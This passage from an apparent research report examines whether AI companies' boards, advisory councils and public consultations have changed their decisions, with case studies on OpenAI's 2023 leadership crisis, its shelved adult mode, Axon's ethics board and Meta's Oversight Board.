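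Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit research centre and later advised the US government on testing AI models. The Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He may well be the director best able to judge a safety report. But he is a former employee who has also helped to oversee a competitor, so he is much more of an outsider to the company than to the industry. He adds depth on a subject OpenAI already employs people to study, while a hospital manager, for example, would bring knowledge from a different field.

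The committee's powers come mainly from outside the company, through conditions OpenAI accepted so that California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. Those states' attorneys general oversee charities based or incorporated there. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions kept the committee's chair off the commercial board and required the commercial directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

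The committee's power to stop a model that passes the company's tests matters because the thresholds for passing reflect OpenAI's own judgment of how much risk is acceptable. The committee doesn't have to accept that judgment, as it would if it could only check for compliance. It could decide that hospitals need more time even though the model had passed.

But a release does not need the committee's approval. After hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, Altman or somebody he names decides whether the model is safe enough, and that decision stands unless the committee intervenes. The committee's members also have other work. Christiano remained an adviser to the government's testing centre, where he agreed to take no part in evaluating models or in anything involving OpenAI.

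The committee was much weaker when it began. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as one of its four members and told it to make recommendations within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had disbanded a team working on AI safety only weeks before. He was still a member when Kolter joined that summer, according to OpenAI, and left in September.

The conditions may not last. A critic interviewed by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because it made selling shares to the public harder. While the agreement stands, directors who disagree with Altman have an unusual advantage because they can point out that OpenAI promised two states that they could disagree with him.

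### Boards at the other developers

The other large developers have no equivalent of the Trust or the Foundation. The most important factor at those companies is whether one person has enough votes to replace the directors. Shares with extra votes are common at founder-led companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* gives SpaceX and Meta as examples.

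| Company | Who has the votes | What happens if outside directors oppose the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half between them | They can dismiss Sundar Pichai, but the two founders can replace them |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder, and one vote per share | They can dismiss Satya Nadella, and no single shareholder can reverse it |
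| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | He is the chief executive and can replace them |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk has significant voting power through special shares | He is the chief executive and can use his votes against them |

Microsoft's outside directors have the most secure position of the four, but they answer to shareholders, who may want the model released sooner. Pichai, unusually, has to persuade two founders who are also directors. They know the technology well, so they could be demanding critics, but they are industry insiders.

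### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, and most of its six members owned no shares in the company. Three were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were D'Angelo, Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three votes were not enough to dismiss anyone, so the outsiders needed the vote of at least one executive.

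On Friday, November 17, Sutskever joined them and they dismissed Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview six months later. She said the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund and that the arrangement was temporary. Toner also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

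That last complaint is the most relevant to decisions about releases. In her 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 about three new GPT-4 features. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the model in India without the joint board's approval, and the outside directors heard about it from an employee in a corridor. If this account is right, the directors were trying to supervise releases with information they could not trust. Adams and Ferreira's model explains why a chief executive might tell an independent board less. The simplest remedy is for directors to ask for the documents, as Toner did.

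Relations had worsened further in October 2023, when Toner published an academic paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its own chatbot. By her account, Altman then tried to get her off the board by misleading other directors. Toner had voiced a different view, as outside directors are supposed to do, though she did so in public and about her own company.

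The attempt to remove Altman began to fail almost immediately. Investors pressed for his return. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only just before the public did, offered to hire him, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, since many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

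The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. The first, Mira Murati, soon supported Altman's return. Sutskever signed the employees' letter too and said he regretted his part in the decision. On the night of November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back under a new board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not regain his board seat until the following March.

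### The review and the testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. A summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research. They also found that the old board had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer.

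OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers asked or what witnesses told them. The directors who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and they had some reason to hope for a result that would let the company move on. But the summary did not completely vindicate Altman, since it confirmed that the old board had the right to dismiss him.

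The finding on safety contradicts Toner less directly than it may seem to, because a director can think a product is safe enough and still conclude that the chief executive misreports how the company checked it. That breakdown in trust would matter for the next product.

More detail came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025. The court released a transcript within weeks. He said that, at the outside directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of its evidence was screenshots from Murati. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear, and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

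Sutskever also testified that he had wanted Altman removed for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He said he had not checked some of the memo's claims with the people they concerned, and had since learned to value first-hand knowledge. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to him, directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and Toner was the most supportive. Toner has disputed his account of her part.

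His testimony is better evidence than the podcast or the summary in one respect, because he gave it under oath and much of it embarrassed him. But he was describing events from two years earlier, and by then he had fallen out with both sides. He is most convincing about what he himself wrote and expected.

### Powerless, or careless?

On one reading, the episode shows that outside directors at an AI company have no real power. They had clear legal authority and no personal fortune at stake, yet their decision lasted less than a week. The company could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and both the staff and Microsoft sided with Altman. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, where they argued that companies' own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and called for governments to regulate.

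On the other reading, the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. They dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive, without first finding a successor who would support the decision. They relied heavily on second-hand evidence and gave Microsoft almost no notice. They would not tell employees what Altman had done, so many people who might have accepted a well-explained dismissal had no reasons to weigh against their loyalty to him and their shares in the company.

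The usual defence of the secrecy, which Toner has also given, is that Altman would have rallied his allies if he had known what was coming. That explains why the directors did not warn him on Thursday, but not why they still had no examples to offer on Sunday. By then secrecy no longer protected them, and an account of the safety approvals might have won over some researchers.

We can't know whether a better-prepared board would have changed the outcome. The second reading has more direct evidence, since the lawyers' summary and Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, both describe a hasty process. But the first could still be right, because a careful explanation might have made little difference with $86 billion at stake and a job offer from Microsoft. The most reasonable conclusion is that directors can dismiss a chief executive only if enough of the staff will work for the next one, and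 that these directors made no serious attempt to find out whether enough would.

The directors also had milder options. A board that distrusts what it hears about safety reviews can ask the reviewers to report to it directly, or require its own approval before a launch. Such steps give employees much less reason to revolt, because no leader is removed. OpenAI's committee now has a similar power to halt a release, which lets directors block one model without putting the company at risk.

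The designated seat could give Anthropic's employees a vote on which director holds the deciding vote on the board. They would then not have to threaten to leave, which might make a similar dispute calmer. The seat would also make staff support part of the formal rules, so trustees who wanted to change the company's direction would need to explain themselves to employees well before acting.

### Decisions that boards have changed

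One documented case is the first set of recommendations from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, at the end of its 90-day review, the committee proposed that it become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Kolter, with the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI accepted, which changed how it supervises releases and meant that Altman gave up his place on the committee. But he had been a member when it made the proposals, and critics had attacked his membership from the start, so it is hard to say how much the outside directors had to persuade him.

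OpenAI's reversal of its plan for the nonprofit is better evidence of outside influence, because the original plan is on record and outsiders had urged the change. In December 2024 the board published a proposal under which the nonprofit would have kept a large stake but given up control of the business. In May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, the board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Aprill considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign may also have contributed. However, the most influential outsiders were state officials who could have gone to court, and they had to convince the directors.

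Both cases concern how OpenAI governs itself. There seems to be no public record of outside directors at any of these six companies stopping a model or delaying its release over the chief executive's objection. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever done so, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may never have intervened, or it may have delayed several models without disclosing it. It may also have changed a launch without a formal vote, if executives added safeguards because they expected the committee to ask for them.

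Aprill says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public. Anthropic's share sale changes this slightly, because American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement that executives knew about, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote explaining the resignation. A director who lost an argument about a dangerous model could therefore make that argument public by resigning.

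## Have advisory councils changed AI companies' decisions?

A member of an advisory council has no vote, and if she resigns in protest, no securities rule requires the company to publish her letter. She can only try to persuade or embarrass the company's leaders, who may have chosen her. Technology companies have been setting up such councils for about a decade. Most of the advice stays private, but a few disputes have become public in enough detail to compare the council's advice with what the company did next. The best-documented recent case concerns OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica.

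### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight members, with backgrounds in psychology, psychiatry, public health and the study of how people use computers. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI for people of all ages. The company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

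OpenAI had already consulted many of these experts informally. While developing parental controls, it asked some of them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. It credits them with shaping the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar but larger consultation, in which more than 170 mental health experts helped improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its own standard dropped by 65% to 80%. In both cases, the experts advised OpenAI on how to do something it had already decided to do.

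With erotica, the question was whether to offer it at all. A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December. He had not warned employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The council had met in person for the first time the week before, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* says that meeting focused on the benefits of AI. If Altman's post surprised the staff, the people who ran the meeting may not have known to ask the council about erotica.

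Two months earlier, in an August podcast, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). When critics objected to the October plan to allow written erotica, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the feature to R-rated films. An avatar and written erotica are different products, so he may not have seen this as a reversal. But his public position had changed considerably in two months without any known advice from the council, and it might change back without advice too.

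In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on its progress with the feature, known as adult mode. The members reportedly all opposed it, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use the feature. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, the company had already told them it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

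The unanimity is significant because OpenAI had not filled the council with opponents of chatbot companionship. Council member Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech had told Ars Technica that a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". If the report of unanimity is right, she still opposed adult mode.

OpenAI had missed its December date by then and was aiming for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now" (Android Authority, 2026). On March 26 it confirmed that adult mode was on hold indefinitely. It still had not set a launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reviewed the plan for Brazilian readers.

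### Who or what stopped adult mode

OpenAI had published a plan, its advisers told it to stop, and about two months later it did. This sequence suggests that the advisers influenced the decision, but OpenAI was also under pressure to stop from many other people and problems.

OpenAI employees were among the critics of its planned erotic chatbot. The Decoder reports that staff warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and chats replacing real relationships. Some questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue contributed to their decision to leave (Business Today, 2026). Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after she raised concerns about the plan. OpenAI says her dismissal was unrelated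 to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false" (TechRadar).

Some investors objected on commercial grounds, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this objection may have decided the matter. That is the outlet's inference, though a reasonable one. OpenAI was preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public. It also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week had listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

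The product also didn't work well enough. OpenAI estimates users' ages from the way they use ChatGPT, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would let through about 12 million of them without other safeguards. OpenAI responded that its system performs as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Engineers also had trouble training the models, which they had previously trained to avoid sexual content. When they added such material to the training data, the models also described illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out.

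OpenAI was dropping other projects, too. In the same week, it announced that it would close its video app, Sora, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through. Executives wanted to concentrate on coding tools and a single "super app". Nobody has reported that the council opposed Sora, yet OpenAI closed it, so the general retreat could have been enough to stop adult mode as well. But OpenAI intended to launch adult mode with text only, which takes far less computing power than video, so saving resources is a weaker explanation for stopping adult mode than for closing Sora.

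OpenAI's stated reason is the best evidence that the council had an influence. The company said it would not decide until it had long-term research on how erotic conversations and emotional attachment to a chatbot affect people, which is almost exactly the council's first warning. But employees had raised similar worries, and less than three weeks earlier the company had explained the delay as a matter of priorities. A company backing out of an announced product may also prefer giving a scientific reason to admitting that its investors were embarrassed. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to staff and investors. Neither that article nor AFP's report mentions the council.

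The council may have had more effect through the press than in the January meeting. The Wall Street Journal published the members' objections after the early March delay and before the indefinite hold. By the end of the month, investors worried about OpenAI's reputation could see the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in headlines. If that coverage helped to stop the product, the council changed the decision by making launching it more embarrassing, and only because somebody disclosed a private discussion.

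OpenAI would probably have delayed adult mode even without the council's objections. The age checks alone gave it good reason to, and investors had leverage that the advisers lacked. The members' objections added to a case that other people were already making. In January, the company reportedly intended to go ahead despite the members' unanimous opposition, which is the most direct evidence of what their advice could do by itself.

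### A council that never met and a panel that published

An advisory council can fail before it gives any advice, as Google's did in 2019. On March 26, the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people to advise it on ethical questions such as face recognition and biased algorithms. Within a week, one of the eight had declined the invitation. Google employees were meanwhile signing a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on gay and transgender people. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google said that the council "can’t function as we wanted" and closed it, Time reported.

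Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed the petition, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The magazine asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, criticised Google for not telling the council's members who they would be working with. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out that the company had never explained how it chose them.

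The episode shows a problem with using a council to widen a company's views. Google had defended James's appointment as a way to bring in different viewpoints, and she did hold opinions rare among its staff. Her critics answered that someone who rejects the equal standing of people the technology may harm should not help set its ethics. Any company that wants unfamiliar views will eventually face this argument. Google abandoned the council without settling the argument, so its leaders learned nothing from the members. Employees, however, got Google to change a decision in about a week. They had also changed one in 2018, when their protests made Google back away from a military contract and led it to write the principles that the council was supposed to help apply.

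DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, had earlier tried a more open arrangement for its health division. The division had built Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of kidney injury, and the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients for that purpose. After a public outcry over the deal in 2016, DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. The reviewers could question staff, spend a budget on their own investigations and publish an annual report.

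They used that freedom in their first report, in July 2017, criticising the lack of clarity in the original agreement with the hospital and saying that DeepMind should have involved patients and the public sooner. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. It became more open about its contracts and consulted patients more. But DeepMind would have had to change something anyway, because Britain's data protection regulator had ruled against the Royal Free two days before the report came out, and journalists had been pursuing the story for over a year.

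In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers urged DeepMind Health to explain how it intended to make money and how it would keep its distance from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Five months later, Google announced that the Streams team would move into Google itself. It then ended the review panel, on the grounds that a body designed for a British business would not suit a global one. Google said that hospitals would keep control of their patients' data, but the move was still a large step away from the separation the panel had urged.

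### Axon's ethics board

Axon's dealings with its ethics board provide the clearest example of a company taking a council's advice, and also of a company ignoring it. Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that American police wear, but it is not a frontier AI developer.

Axon set up the board in 2018 with academics, civil liberties specialists and people with police experience. In its first report, published in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and noted that the technology made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the recommendation and said the company would not sell face matching on its cameras for the time being.

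The board appears to have had real influence on Axon's decision. It gave its reasons in public and the company adopted them, at some risk that a competitor would take the business. But Axon was also under considerable pressure from elsewhere. San Francisco had banned its own police from using face recognition a month earlier, California's legislature was considering a ban on its use with body cameras, and civil rights groups had been campaigning on the subject. Axon also had no body cameras with face recognition on sale, so it gave up only possible future business. It probably decided earlier and more firmly because of the board.

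Three years later, the board considered whether Axon should let a few police forces try a drone armed with a Taser. After about a year of discussion, it voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, in May 2022, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, along with a network of cameras to guide them. The plan was much broader than the trial the board had rejected, and the members had almost no time to consider it.

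Within days, nine of the twelve members resigned and Axon paused the project. Smith already knew the board's advice, because it had just voted on a smaller version of the idea, and he had plainly not changed his mind. He paused the project only after a public row, in which the resignations played a large part. Like the leaked objections to adult mode, the resignations worked by making the plan harder to pursue. They also removed from the board most of the people who might have objected to a later plan.

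Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had started testing Axon body cameras that could recognise the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list. Smith described the test as early research rather than a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old board, was concerned that the company was going ahead without enough public debate and outside scrutiny. The test does not necessarily contradict the old board's advice, because the board objected to the technology as it was in 2019 and accuracy has improved since, but the board no longer existed to judge whether Axon had met its conditions.

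### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power than any of these councils, though over a narrow area. It started work in 2020 and reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust whose money the company cannot take back. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta can reject these recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

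The Oversight Board's binding rulings have changed Facebook's decisions. In its first five rulings, in January 2021, the Board overturned Facebook four times. That May, it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but objected that the suspension was indefinite, a penalty not in Facebook's rules. Facebook then set a term of two years. The original decision is on record, so the change is clear, and the objection probably caused it, because the change came soon afterward and Facebook had no other apparent reason to make it.

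The Board also publishes what happens to its recommendations. By the Board's count at the end of 2025, Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three quarters of more than 300. This is a much better record than any AI developer has published for its advisers. But as with the FDA's committees, the rate is a poor measure of influence. "Progress" includes unfinished work, and companies most readily accept proposals that require little of them or that their own staff already wanted. A request to translate the rules into Punjabi, which Meta carried out, counts as much as a proposal that would reduce Meta's revenue.

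Meta made its largest recent policy change without first asking the Board for a policy opinion, as it could have done. On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April, the Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. Later that year, Meta did ask for an opinion on the system of user-written notes that had replaced the fact-checkers, but only on which countries it should consider leaving out when it expanded the system abroad.

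### Councils that help the company

Anthropic created two advisory councils in 2025, and the remits of both call for help more than criticism. In April, it announced an Economic Advisory Council to advise it on AI's effects on jobs and growth and to inform the research agenda of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work (Anthropic, 2025). One of the council's ten members, the economist Anton Korinek, described his role as giving guidance on research and feedback on the company's assessments of its economic impact (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*).

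This is the council closest to the translator's concerns. Anthropic's leaders could learn unwelcome facts from better research, for example that a new model was putting translators out of work faster than expected, and this could change what they believe. But the economists' remit does not include advising the company on whether to release the model, or whether to release it more slowly, and there is no public record that they have tried to influence such a choice.

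The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council followed in August. Anthropic (2025) named 11 members, including two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defence. The company said they would help it find valuable uses of AI for the United States and its allies and deepen its partnerships with government. Reuters described the aim as closer ties with Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* more bluntly described the council as a way to secure the company's place in a lucrative market. Anthropic already had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department.

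A council like this brings in knowledge that software engineers lack. Someone who has run the Pentagon will know how it reacts when a supplier says no. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused contract terms on how the military could use its technology, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The council members may have advised Anthropic to refuse the terms, or had no say, or advised it to accept them, in which case the company rejected their advice. Whatever their role, a council full of former officials did not keep the company on good terms with the government or stop it from turning down a powerful customer.

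One member, Richard Fontaine, is also one of the Trust's trustees. A trustee who knows the company's defence business will ask better questions about it, so his two roles need not conflict. They would be harder to combine if the Trust ever had to decide whether that business was going too far.

OpenAI's newest council also has a limited task. In late August 2026, the company began training a model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, introduces an independent group to guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. Mathematicians have an obvious interest in that process and may well improve it, but the model had already changed their field by the time OpenAI announced the group.

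### The charge that councils are public relations

Critics have long argued that companies create these councils to look responsible, and many of the experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted about Google's council made versions of this argument. Rashida Richardson, then at the research institute AI Now, said that unless a company discloses how it picks members and what they may do, outsiders cannot tell whether a council is a moral compass or "another rubber stamp". Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that ethics board members have other jobs, so they meet rarely and discuss things at a high level. She thought such a board provides insight at best and cover at worst. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel's recommendation stopping a company from doing what the market demands.

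Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research organisation Data & Society, made a distinction that fits the later cases. He said that ethics can mean the daily work of finding and reducing harm, or it can mean judging whether a product should exist at all, and that companies welcome the first but are terrified of the second. OpenAI took its advisers' suggestions on parental controls but reportedly told the same kind of advisers that it would go ahead with erotica regardless. Meta adopted a system without asking its Board, then consulted the Board about where to expand it.

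Several facts about OpenAI's council also support the charge. The company introduced it while families were suing over suicides but, as Ars Technica pointed out, appointed no specialist in suicide prevention. It gave the members no public way to register disagreement. A later version of its announcement lists only six members, without Przybylski or the Stanford psychiatrist Sara Johansen. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quotes a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's own head of mental health and well-being product policy. She is probably the same person, since the name and field match, though this second announcement doesn't mention the council. If so, the company lost an outside critic but gained an employee who can influence its products every day, much as Anthropic did when it hired Cuéllar from the Trust.

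Defenders of councils can reasonably reply that a company seeking good publicity may still end up with a council that constrains it, because the publicity depends on the members' continued support. Axon's board made the company look responsible for four years, which is why its members' resignations did so much damage. OpenAI could not easily dismiss a warning about adult mode from experts it had chosen and praised. The same warning from anonymous consultants might have received no press coverage.

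A second reply is that the public record is skewed towards failure, because when an executive quietly drops a bad idea after talking to an adviser, nobody resigns and newspapers have nothing to report. That is possible, so these cases don't show that councils never work in private. But companies have good reason to publicise their successes. OpenAI, for example, said that its experts had improved the wording of alerts to parents. No frontier developer appears to have said that a council talked it out of releasing a model, though doing so would reflect well on the company.

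Critics usually propose giving councils power. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, said that such a group must have the authority to refuse projects. The record of Meta's Oversight Board partly supports this view, since its binding rulings have changed far more than a similar number of suggestions would have. But Meta gave the Board authority only over posts and kept the large policy decisions for itself. A council that could veto a model's release would be closer to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than to an ordinary advisory council.

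The charge that advisory councils are public relations is too simple as an account of motives, which nobody can observe and which probably vary within a company. But it has been a fairly good predictor of what happens when a council opposes something the chief executive wants. The table applies the three tests to each case.

| Council and question | What it advised | Was it heard? | Did leaders change their minds? | Did the decision change? |
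|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being experts on parental controls, 2025 | Which controls to build first and how to word alerts | Yes | Not known | Yes, on details, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's well-being council on erotic chats, 2026 | Not to launch | Yes, by the company, though perhaps not by Altman in person | Not known | OpenAI shelved the plan, but had several other strong reasons |
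| Google's council, 2019 | Nothing | No | No | No |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2017 | More openness and earlier contact with patients | Yes | DeepMind admitted mistakes, after a regulator's ruling | Partly |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2018 | Distance from Alphabet | Yes | No sign of it | No, the team moved into Google |
| Axon's board on face recognition, 2019 | Not to put it on body cameras yet | Yes | Smith accepted the argument publicly | Probably, though laws and campaigns pushed the same way |
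| Axon's board on armed drones, 2022 | Not to run a trial | Yes | No | Not because of the advice, but the resignations helped to bring about a pause |
| Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts | To restore or remove them | Yes | Not necessary | Yes, because the rulings bind Meta |
| Meta's Oversight Board on general policies | More than 300 changes | Yes, with public replies | Seldom known | Often, but the count doesn't separate small changes from large ones |
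| Meta's Oversight Board on fact-checking, January 2025 | Nothing beforehand, because Meta did not ask | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's economic council | Guidance on research | Probably | Not known | Perhaps the research agenda, with no known effect on releases |
| Anthropic's national security council | Not public | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI's mathematics group, 2026 | Not yet public | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

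## Have public consultations changed what AI companies do?

OpenAI's well-being experts opposed erotic chats in January 2026. Five months earlier, the company had published the results of an exercise with about a thousand members of the public, a large share of whom favoured allowing such chats. AI companies have consulted ordinary people in several ways since 2023, and these exercises can reach people nobody would put on an expert council, such as the translator. Most ended with a published report. In a few, outsiders can trace participants' opinions into the rules a company writes for its models.

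### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, for example when somebody asks for help with political advertising. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to find out whether people agree with the Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. The participants did not read the Spec itself.

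OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies by applying the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so the agreement may partly reflect that training. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

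OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new wording. In one, a model drafted amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product changes already under way. OpenAI didn't show participants the final wording, so it may not be what they meant.

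OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's account of what happened to three of the proposals. OpenAI changed the Spec's wording on political persuasion from allowing "general persuasive political content" to allowing content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted the models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and built safeguards. When OpenAI updated the Spec that September, it credited the consultation with several improvements.

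This is good evidence that the public changed the text, because the old wording is on record and OpenAI explains why it changed it. But the change was small. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications from changes of principle, and the political amendment looks like a clarification, since the Spec already allowed persuasion aimed at a general audience. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt proposals to change higher-authority rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

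On erotica, OpenAI admits that participants judged the replies in isolation, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot, which were the expert council's two main objections. So the public and the experts may have disagreed mostly because OpenAI asked them different questions. Someone who approves of one erotic story for one adult may still oppose offering such stories to everyone who passes an unreliable age check. The public's support also doesn't explain Altman's announcement that October, because OpenAI said the support matched what it already intended.

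Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published, in *CoVal*, about 15,000 criteria from the study for judging replies to 986 requests. Many of the criteria are in participants' own words. They offer the collection as a way to measure the gap between how models behave and how people want them to behave. In a test on new replies, the group's criteria were only a rough guide to what any one participant wanted. A participant preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

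Before this exercise, OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people by the time it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company credits public feedback with many changes to the Spec since the first version. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

### A constitution written by the public

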